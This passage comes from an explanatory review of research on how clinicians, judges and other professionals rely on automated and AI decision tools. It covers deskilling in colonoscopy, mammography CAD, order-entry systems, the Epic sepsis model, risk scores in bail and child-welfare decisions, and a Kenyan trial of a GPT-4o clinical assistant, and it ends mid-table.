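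Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary practice, which might offset any loss of skill caused by the tool. The study had no endoscopists who worked entirely without the tool, so it can't separate the two effects. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, calls the results reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the tool. The editorial also reports that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, although all the doctors in that study were experienced.

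Two doctors, Henry and East (2026), drew a more worrying conclusion from the Japanese data in their letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They pointed out that endoscopists without the tool had found more large adenomas, and had found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of those using it. They suggested that the tool may distract doctors from dangerous growths with trivial ones. If so, a hospital's adenoma detection rate could rise while its patients became less safe.

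The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small and that patients in the two groups probably differed in unrecorded ways. The cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across, large enough that a tool designed to point out small, subtle growths should make little difference.

The reply gives rates of 4.6% without the tool and 3.0% with it for high-grade adenomas, whose cells are close to becoming cancerous. It also gives counts of 79 and 72, which are 3.4% and 3.1% of the 2,356 patients in each group. The published percentages would make sense as shares of all the growths found. A tool that finds many extra small growths reduces the share that are serious, even if doctors find as many serious ones as before.

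This does not remove the difference in invasive cancers, of which endoscopists found 31 without the tool and 16 with it. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. If the gap arose because sicker patients ended up in the rooms without the tool, the matching failed to make the two groups comparable. That would weaken the comparison between rooms. It would matter less for the finding that unassisted detection held up over time, as long as the difference between the groups stayed about the same.

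### Norwegian doctors before, during and after using a tool

The Polish and Japanese endoscopists still used a tool for some of their work while researchers measured their unassisted performance. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) removed the tool altogether. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked first without a tool, then with one, and then without it again, each aiming to complete at least 100 colonoscopies per phase. Mori also co-authored the Polish study.

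The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of five millimetres or more. Unlike an adenoma detection rate, this measure doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of the polyp's size. The inexperienced doctors had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the experienced ones more than 1,000.

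| | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. As a group, they kept more than half of the gain after losing it, mostly because of a change in who did the colonoscopies. Three inexperienced doctors with below-average detection rates performed 299 colonoscopies in the first phase and 56 in the last. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between doctors, detection barely changed between those two phases (odds ratio 1.03).

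That result could still hide a small loss. Patients in the last phase were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences would be expected to raise polyp detection. The inexperienced doctors also had more than a year of extra practice, but Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after about 300 colonoscopies, so the practice may not have made much difference.

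For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for detection between the first and last phases was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). At the lower end, detection would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the Polish one. The Norwegian trial therefore found no clear evidence of deskilling among experienced doctors, but it did not rule out substantial deskilling. Its interval overlaps with the Polish one (0.53 to 0.89), so the two results may be more compatible than their conclusions suggest.

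Three of the six experienced doctors had higher detection rates at the end than at the start, and three had lower ones. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, and another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. The second doctor did only 47 colonoscopies in the last phase, so much of that rise could be chance.

The first phase also gives a baseline from before the doctors used the tool in the trial, so lowered performance in the control arm can't explain the results. From this baseline, the inexperienced doctors gained 7.6 points with the tool, while the experienced doctors gained nothing. The 7.6-point gain is evidence that tools can improve detection, although some of it may have come from practice.

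### Why the colonoscopy studies differ

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later independent work of six endoscopists, some of whom had learned colonoscopy with a detection tool and some conventionally. They concluded that training with the tool improved the quality of later colonoscopies, but with only six people, one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

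| Study | Doctors | Unassisted work examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced, four Polish centres | Three months before the tool arrived, and days without it in the next three months | Adenoma detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53 non-beginners, one Japanese centre | Rooms without the tool over three years | No decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 of mixed experience, three Norwegian clinics | Before the tool and after its removal | No clear change |
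| Orzeszko and colleagues | 6, trained with or without a tool | Independent work after training | Better quality after training with the tool |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains why their results differ from the Polish ones. The Polish doctors switched between working with and without the tool, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Deskilling might therefore disappear once people return to working without the tool. But the Japanese doctors also worked both with and without the tool, and their unassisted detection did not decline, so switching cannot be the whole explanation.

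The length of the studies may matter too. Doctors might do worse in the first few months as they adjust to the tool, then learn to work well with and without it. A three-month study would record a dip that a three-year study might average out. The Japanese team could test this by looking separately at the first months after the tool arrived.

The studies may also disagree because they counted different growths. The Polish detection rate included adenomas of any size, but the Norwegian one excluded polyps smaller than five millimetres. If doctors who had used a tool became less likely to notice the smallest growths but still noticed larger ones as often, the Polish rate would fall and the Norwegian rate would not. That would fit the stable number of advanced adenomas in Poland, but it would not explain the Japanese result, because that study also counted small adenomas.

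The sudden increase in work at the Polish centres is another possible cause. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* also cites a 2025 retrospective study of AI in colonoscopy by Takasu and colleagues. The reply concludes that the studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods to settle the matter.

### Lost skill or lowered effort

The Polish doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully on days without the tool. Osmani questioned whether doctors with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The Polish researchers' explanation also partly concerns effort. According to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, they wrote that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without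 it.

In an eye-tracking study cited by Zhou, Troya and colleagues found that people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy video when they had a detection tool. The viewers may have been waiting for a box to appear instead of searching the whole picture. Endoscopists who kept this habit when working without the tool would miss growths they could easily recognise if they looked at them. But the study found this change while people were using the tool, and does not show that it persists afterwards.

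Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, call such a change skill reallocation. Endoscopists who can rely on the tool to watch for growths may pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as bringing hidden folds of the bowel into view. If so, they should have improved at those tasks, but the Polish study did not measure them. Reallocation also does not help patients examined without the tool unless doctors return to their earlier habits.

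Researchers could separate recognition from effort by testing endoscopists on recorded colonoscopies in which experts have already identified every growth. If doctors recognise as many growths as before in the recordings but find fewer in their own patients, they have probably changed how they search. If they also recognise fewer in the recordings, that would suggest they have lost skill, as long as they had good reason to try hard on the test.

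### Skills that faded over years

Airline pilots have used automation for much longer than endoscopists have. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots still controlled the aircraft by hand and scanned the instruments well, including those who said they rarely practised.

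The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When the researchers removed the map display, some struggled to keep track of their position or decide on the next navigation step. They also had difficulty recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered from the flight more often while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

Other research suggests that manual skill can also fade, as Bainbridge expected. Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying.

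Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so they could not measure how much skill any of them had lost. Some might always have found navigation without a map difficult. Still, the link with wandering thoughts suggests that keeping pilots mentally involved in what the automation is doing could protect these skills without switching it off. An experiment would have to confirm this, because pilots who navigate better may simply find it easier to stay interested.

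Forgetting is easier to recognise when people can no longer do a task at all. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. The system followed conventional software rules and did not use AI. Lenharo reports that when the accountants lost the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

Low effort is a less convincing explanation here than in the colonoscopy studies, because trying harder does little to help someone who can't remember the steps of a procedure. But after ten years, some of an office's staff may have joined after the system arrived and never learned to work without it.

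The accounting system also took over whole tasks, so the accountants lost more practice than endoscopists, who still steer the instrument, inspect the bowel and decide what to remove.

### Skills that learners never acquired

Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, randomly assigned 52 software engineers to do a basic coding task with or without an AI assistant. Everyone could search the web and read instructions. All of them then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, Lenharo reports.

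The quiz covered material from the task the engineers had just completed, so the result is better evidence of never-skilling than of lost skill, though only on a small scale. A single task can't show whether they would have caught up later, for example when their code failed and they had to work out why.

The group with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. Engineers need this skill to check an assistant's code. A company that judged its junior engineers only by the code they produced might not notice the gap until the assistant made a mistake that none of them could find.

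The effect may depend on which part of the work the tool does. A coding assistant can supply a finished answer that the learner copies without understanding. A detection tool draws a box around a growth, but the trainee still has to examine and identify it, and can learn from each correct box. That might explain why the trainees studied by Orzeszko and colleagues did well later without help, although there were very few of them.

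The seven inexperienced doctors in Norway found more polyps while they had the tool, but showed no clear improvement over their original performance after losing it. They seem to have learned little from the boxes. The trial had no group of similar doctors who worked unassisted throughout, so we can't tell whether they would have learned more without the tool.

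## Records from tools in routine use

Hospitals, courts and welfare agencies record their staff's decisions, sometimes more than a million of them. These records cover years of real work, but managers, not researchers, decided who would get an AI tool and when. To judge the tool's effect, researchers have to find a fair comparison, such as the same hospital before it bought the tool, or the same radiologist at a clinic without it.

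### Computer-aided detection in mammography, 1998–2009

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms in 1998. The software marked suspicious areas on the image, and the radiologist decided whether any of them needed further tests. Early laboratory studies tested it on selected mammograms of known cancers and found that it marked most of the cancers. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, increased its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

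In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of CAD in everyday practice. They examined 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 centres in three US states. Seven of the centres adopted CAD during that time, and their results changed as follows.

| Seven centres that adopted CAD | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
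| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The fall in specificity means that radiologists called back about 30 more of every 1,000 women without cancer. The rise in sensitivity could be due to chance, because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. Fenton and colleagues estimated that, if the rise was real, radiologists recalled about 157 extra women and sent 15 for biopsy to find one more cancer. That cancer might be a ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. This form's share of the cancers found rose from 28% to 37%.

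The main confounder is that centres chose whether to buy CAD. The seven that bought it had previously recalled fewer women than the other 36, so their figures might have moved towards the average anyway. But their specificity fell below the other centres' 89.2%, which regression to the mean would not explain.

A follow-up study of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres found a much smaller drop in specificity, from 91.9% to 91.4% at the centres that adopted CAD, and no change in sensitivity, according to NEJM Clinician. The drop may have been smaller because radiologists had learned to dismiss more of the marks, or because the seven centres in the first study were unusual. A study by Gromet, however, found that CAD increased a single radiologist's sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*.

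Both of Fenton's studies covered a period when many radiologists were new to CAD and most mammograms were on film. Lehman and colleagues therefore looked at digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists had read 495,818 of these with CAD and 129,807 without. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. Specificity was almost identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit.

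Radiologists who use CAD may differ in skill from those who don't, so Lehman and colleagues also compared 107 radiologists with themselves. These radiologists had read some mammograms with CAD and some without, often because they worked at more than one site. They seemed to miss more cancers with CAD, as their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it.

One possible explanation is that radiologists missed some cancers because the software had not marked them. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier reading experiment in which radiologists were less likely to act on a visible abnormality if CAD had not marked it. Missing a cancer for this reason would be an omission error, and it would match the drop in sensitivity when newer AI failed to flag a cancer.

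Although the study included many mammograms, this result depends on a small number of missed cancers. The 107 radiologists read 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's overall cancer rate, about 230 of those women would have had cancer, and the radiologists would have missed about 24. A few more misses in this group would have narrowed the gap considerably. Radiologists might also have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

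CAD also raised so many false alarms that its correct marks were hard to pick out. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even on the most optimistic view, CAD would help a radiologist find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. That many false marks could easily cause alert fatigue.

These results are out of date because today's software works differently. Older programs tended to mark specks of calcium, which is why they mostly helped with early cancers in the ducts. Newer programs learn from large collections of mammograms with known outcomes. They can also rate the whole examination, which a clinic can use to sort its work instead of asking the radiologist to check several marks on every image.

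Results from routine use of a newer tool look much better. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The software labelled some examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a warning prompted the radiologist to look again. The warning came after the radiologist's first judgement, which should limit anchoring.

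The radiologists in the German study chose which examinations to read with the AI, and could see some of its labels before choosing. The researchers adjusted for this but could not be sure they had removed its effect. Randomised trials of mammography AI avoid this problem.

### Computerised order entry in children's hospitals

With computerised order entry, doctors enter prescriptions and test requests on a screen instead of writing them on paper. The software can then check each order and warn about it, as it did before the antibiotic overdose at UCSF. Only the checking is decision support, but moving orders from paper to a screen can also change how quickly a patient gets treatment.

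Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced a commercial order-entry system hospital-wide over six days in October 2002. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (2005), Han, Carcillo and colleagues studied children transferred there from other hospitals for specialised care. They expected to find that the system had saved lives. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.8%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.6%), whereas about 15 would have died at the earlier rate. Adjusted for other factors that affect mortality, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the change (confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

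The most likely cause is delay. Before the change, staff could order drugs while a child was still on the way. Afterwards, they had to wait until a clerk had registered the child on arrival. Doctors then needed several minutes to enter an order that had taken a few seconds on paper, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Computerized order entry system associated with increased pediatric mortality*. The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006) adds that a nurse had to activate each order and the pharmacy had to process it before anyone could give the drug. Ready-made sets of common orders were not working, the computers sometimes seemed to freeze, and the new routine took doctors and nurses away from the bedside.

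The rise in deaths in Pittsburgh is hard to attribute to the software because the hospital changed several things at once. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006) lists five changes, including computerised ordering and the move of the hospital's drugs from a nearby pharmacy to a central one. Comparing deaths before and after measures the combined effect of all five, along with anything else that changed that autumn.

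The season could also have affected deaths, because the five months after the change ran from October to March. But The Hospitalist notes that deaths were higher than in the same five months before the change.

Other hospitals did not see the same rise.

| Hospital | Patients | Death rate before | Death rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Children transferred from other hospitals | 2.8% | 6.6% |
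| Seattle | Children in intensive care | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Packard, Stanford | All inpatients except obstetric patients | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Riyadh | Intensive care patients aged 12 and over | 23.4% | 20.8% |

Seattle Children's Hospital is the closest comparison to Pittsburgh, since it bought its system from the same company a year later. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) found a fall in deaths there that could have been due to chance. The death rate also fell, from 9.6% to 6.3%, among the 284 of 2,533 patients who had come from another hospital. An increase in the odds like Pittsburgh's would have raised that group's rate to about 26%, a change detectable even in a small study.

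Staff at the Packard hospital had several years to learn from Pittsburgh and Seattle before they started using the same company's system in 2007. The hospital's chief medical information officer, Christopher Longhurst, described the preparation in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013). His team adapted the software extensively and discussed the published research every month. They also reported deaths to the board as one of 32 measures, because of what had happened in Pittsburgh.

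Longhurst and his colleagues reported in 2010 that Packard's adjusted death rate was 20% lower in the 18 months after it introduced order entry, though the confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 40%. Their comparison period began in January 2001, so any improvement in care over almost seven years could have contributed. In Stanford Medicine (2010), Longhurst called the link a statistical correlation.

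Longhurst doubts that the software's drug warnings were responsible, because Packard's rate of harm from medication was already low and did not change significantly. But urgent drugs, scans and laboratory results arrived faster after a doctor ordered them. He suggests that this may have saved lives, just as slower treatment may have led to deaths in Pittsburgh. If he is right, the hospitals' results differed mainly because of changes in how quickly patients got urgent treatment.

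Longhurst also says that the extra deaths in Pittsburgh all occurred in the first three months, and that the hospital later reversed the problem. If so, the five months that Han and colleagues studied were mostly a period of adjustment. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients*, a study of an emergency department that found no change in deaths, similarly criticises the Pittsburgh study for comparing 13 months of data from before the change with only five from after it. A short follow-up can still be useful, because a hospital needs to know about the first few months as well as the eventual result.

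To prepare for computerized order entry, hospital staff in Riyadh spent a year creating order sets and converting existing paper ones. Technicians were on hand day and night for the first two weeks of use. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome* (Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues, 2011) found no change in intensive care deaths after adjustment (odds ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.7 to 1.3). The study had enough patients to detect a rise of about five percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one.

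Careful preparation therefore looks important, but the evidence for it comes largely from people who led the successful projects. The hospitals' patients also differed. *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006) reports that seven experts called the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies "almost non-comparable" because their design and implementation differed so much.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

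Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to many large American hospitals. The software included a model that repeatedly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from data in the record. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before independent researchers had published a large test of it.

Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) ran such a test at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. At the hospital's chosen threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays.

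| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all stays. About one flag in eight was correct. The earlier invented example had a similar rate, one in seven, but it assumed a tool that catches 80% of cases.

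Correct flags were often of little use because clinicians had already acted. Only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one the model could have helped them treat sooner.

The model also ranked patients by risk less accurately than Epic had reported. Researchers measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. Epic reported AUCs from 0.76 to 0.83, while Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

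Part of that gap may come from disagreement over when sepsis begins, which is the main difficulty in interpreting the study. Wong and colleagues used official criteria based on test results, treatment and signs of organ failure. If a developer instead dates sepsis from the moment doctors start treating it, the model's score can improve because it detects that they have ordered antibiotics. Epic objected that hospitals need to adjust the threshold to their own patients. A different threshold would change the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC.

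*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), a later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues, supports the concern about late warnings. It counted only the model's scores from before clinicians had shown that they suspected sepsis, for example by ordering a blood culture. Those scores ranked patients little better than chance. In effect, some of the model's apparent accuracy had come from signs in the record that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

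The number of alerts can also change when the mix of patients changes. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, many patients had fevers and abnormal vital signs from the virus. Michigan turned off the model's alerts in April 2020 because there were too many false ones.

Epic released a revised version in 2022. According to the health news outlet STAT, it relied less on clinicians' antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own records. The first two changes address problems that researchers found in Michigan. The third makes the new model harder to judge from outside, because hospitals that train it on their own patients end up with somewhat different tools, and good results at one would be only a rough guide to another. The Michigan figures do not apply to the revised version either.

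### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override many of the alerts they see when prescribing drugs, and many of those overrides are appropriate. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined about two million prescriptions at an American academic medical centre. The software raised 157,483 alerts, and clinicians overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate.

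Together, these figures suggest that clinicians wrongly overrode about a quarter of all alerts, though the rate varied widely by type of alert.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Share of all such alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergies | 77% | 92% | about 6% |
| Dose in kidney disease | 78% | 12% | about 69% |

Clinicians overrode the allergy alerts and the kidney alerts about equally often. They were usually right to override the allergy alerts, perhaps because the record listed an old or mild reaction, but usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. The override rate alone would not show this difference.

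Overrides in intensive care were more often appropriate. Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) reviewed 2,448 of them in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* and judged 82% appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. This sixfold difference suggests that the reviewers' judgements reflected real differences in risk, but it doesn't prove that accepting the alerts would have prevented the harm, since clinicians may have to take more risks with the sickest patients.

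These studies covered older software that follows written rules, such as a maximum dose for a given level of kidney function. A reviewer can check such a rule against the patient's record. It is harder to say whether a nurse was right to dismiss a risk score of 30%, because a patient with that score will usually stay well.

### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Courts have a similar problem. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial and whether they must pay money first. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. A defendant who turns up to court may still have been a high risk, so a single outcome can't show whether the score was right.

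Kentucky judges could already see such scores before June 2011, when a law required them to consider the score in every bail decision. The law also made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it.

Megan Stevenson (2018) examined more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. When the law took effect, judges released many more defendants without requiring money bail. But the total number of defendants freed before trial rose only slightly, partly because some would have paid bail and gone home anyway. Over the following years, judges gradually returned towards their old habits, reversing most of the change.

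This looks like the opposite of complacency. The judges may have learned little from the scores. They may also have been reacting to missed court dates and new arrests, which rose along with releases. Judges hear about released defendants who commit crimes, but never learn which detained defendants would have caused no trouble. That could make them more cautious even if the scores are accurate.

The main confounder in Stevenson's study is the law itself, which changed much else in Kentucky's criminal justice system, including how the state dealt with drug offences. The law also combined the score with a default decision, which might have had the same effect on its own. In 2013 the state replaced its scoring method, so judges were not using the same tool throughout. Randomised studies of pretrial scores can separate some of these influences.

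In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Alex Albright (2019) found that the judges were more likely to override the default of release without payment for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants with the same scores. Judges in mostly white counties also followed the new default more often than judges elsewhere. The statewide gap between Black and white defendants could therefore widen even if individual judges treated both groups alike.

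Albright could compare only defendants whose records looked similar. Judges often decided by telephone after talking with a court officer for a few minutes, and they may have heard details about the alleged offence that were not in the database. If those details differed systematically between Black and white defendants, they could explain some of the gap. But they could explain all of it only if they mattered after accounting for the charge and the score.

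In a later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright tried to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Judges had the same kind of risk information in all the cases she used, but only some cases came with a recommendation to be lenient. The recommendation made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests that this is because a judge who has followed official advice attracts less blame if the defendant commits a crime. Judges might then follow the advice without trusting it, which would look the same in the records as automation bias.

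### A faulty risk score in Allegheny County

A software fault gave researchers a rare chance to see how professionals respond to wrong advice at work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect decide whether to send someone to investigate the family. Since 2016, a tool has searched public records about the family and given the worker a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a higher predicted chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home. At the highest scores, the tool recommends an investigation by default, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

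For some time after the launch, the software calculated some of its inputs incorrectly, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores correctly and compared them with those the workers had seen.

Suppose a tool shows a score of 18 for two families, but the second family's score should have been 9. A worker who relied only on the displayed score would treat both calls alike. If workers investigate families like the second less often, they must be using other information that points to a lower risk.

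De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers' decisions changed after the tool arrived, which shows that they took notice of it. But they were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even where rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. This finding counts against the idea that automation bias affects all professionals and tasks equally. By contrast, many of the radiologists in Dratsch's study followed wrong suggestions about mammograms.

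A difference between the two tasks may explain the results. A call worker hears the caller describe what has happened to the child, which the score does not take into account, and can look up the family's records. A radiologist examines the same image as the mammography software. The call worker therefore has an independent way to notice that a score looks wrong, like the clinician who knows that a patient who can't walk lives up a flight of stairs.

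The workers may have formed their own view of each call without realising that the scores were faulty. Their view may just have happened to be closer to the correct score than to the displayed one. That would still protect families from the fault, but it would not mean that the workers could recognise the tool's mistakes.

In the study, the "correct" score is only the one that the model would have given with the right inputs. That score can also be wrong about a family, so a worker who resisted the faulty score may have been no nearer the truth. The main confounder is that the fault affected families with particular kinds of information in their records rather than a random set, and workers may have found some of those cases easier to judge without the score.

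### Missing outcomes and reasons

Long records can reveal changes that a short study would miss. If Stevenson had stopped after a few months, she would have reported that the law had changed how Kentucky judges set bail, without seeing that they gradually returned to their earlier practice. Large sets of records also make it possible to study rare outcomes. Fewer than one in 100 screening mammograms is from a woman with cancer, so researchers need hundreds of thousands of mammograms to measure how many cancers radiologists miss.

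A decision can determine which outcomes enter the records. If a judge detains 100 defendants with low risk scores, none of them can miss a court date, so the records cannot show whether 5 or 50 would have done so if released. If a call worker decides against an investigation, nobody visits the family, and any abuse may stay hidden. Researchers can compare strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases, but this only tells them about the defendants on whom those judges disagree.

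Successful advice can even make a tool look less accurate, because staff prevent the outcomes it predicted. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Staff respond quickly and prevent it in 15 of them. The records then show sepsis in 25 of the 100 flagged patients, so the tool's positive predictive value appears to be 25% instead of 40%. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, it would learn to treat patients like those 15 as not at risk.

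Records usually don't show why someone followed or rejected advice. Prescribing software often prompts doctors for a reason when they override an alert, but a busy doctor may pick whichever reason closes the window fastest. A judge who follows a recommendation may find it convincing, or may want protection from criticism. More detailed logs could narrow the possibilities. For example, a hospital could record whether a radiologist opened the AI-marked copy of an X-ray before or after writing down a first opinion, and how long they looked at it. The log would still not record what the radiologist was thinking, or whether a colleague had already pointed out a fracture.

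## Randomised trials in live practice

A randomised trial assigns a tool by chance, whereas in routine use managers or lawmakers decide who gets it and when. If the trial is large enough, the groups with and without the tool will be similar, even in ways that nobody recorded. A difference in outcomes too big to be luck must then come from the tool and how people used it.

### Patients, clinicians or days

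Randomising individual patients is the surest way to get similar groups, because there are so many patients. But the same clinician then treats some patients with the tool and others without it. Suppose a tool keeps pointing out anaemia that a doctor has overlooked in blood results. The doctor starts checking every patient for it, including those in the control group, an effect researchers call contamination. If the tool prevents 20 errors per 1,000 patients, and doctors who have learned from it also prevent 8 per 1,000 control patients, the trial will show a benefit of only 12 per 1,000.

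Contamination can also make a tool look better than it is. If doctors who are used to the tool search less carefully without it, control patients do worse than they would have before the tool was introduced. Some researchers suspect this has happened in colonoscopy trials.

Randomising days is convenient for equipment that staff can't easily switch on and off between patients. It doesn't prevent contamination, because the same people work on both kinds of day. Staff who know the schedule may also book difficult cases for days when the tool is on.

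Randomising clinicians keeps each of them in one condition throughout, although colleagues can still pass on what they have learned. It also makes a trial less precise. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one clinician reveal less than 90 patients of 90 clinicians. If each clinician sees *m* patients, and *ρ* measures how alike their results are (from 0 to 1), the trial needs more patients by a factor of

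1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

With 90 patients per clinician, even an intracluster correlation (*ρ*) of 0.0056 raises the design effect to 1.5, so 9,000 patients provide about as much information as 6,000 independent ones.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Those are the planning figures from a trial at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. As an officer enters the notes, diagnosis and prescription, the tool sends them to GPT-4o and displays the model's assessment as green for no concerns, yellow for minor concerns or red for a critical problem.

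Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 with the tool and 51 without. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer could not realistically alternate between using the tool and working without it without contamination. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, and they analysed results for 9,347.

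The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of family physicians judged the reported events. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which officers had the tool.

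Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), so the raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment, however, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The reversal probably occurred because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. With only about six officers per clinic, chance can easily produce such imbalances. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect.

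| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
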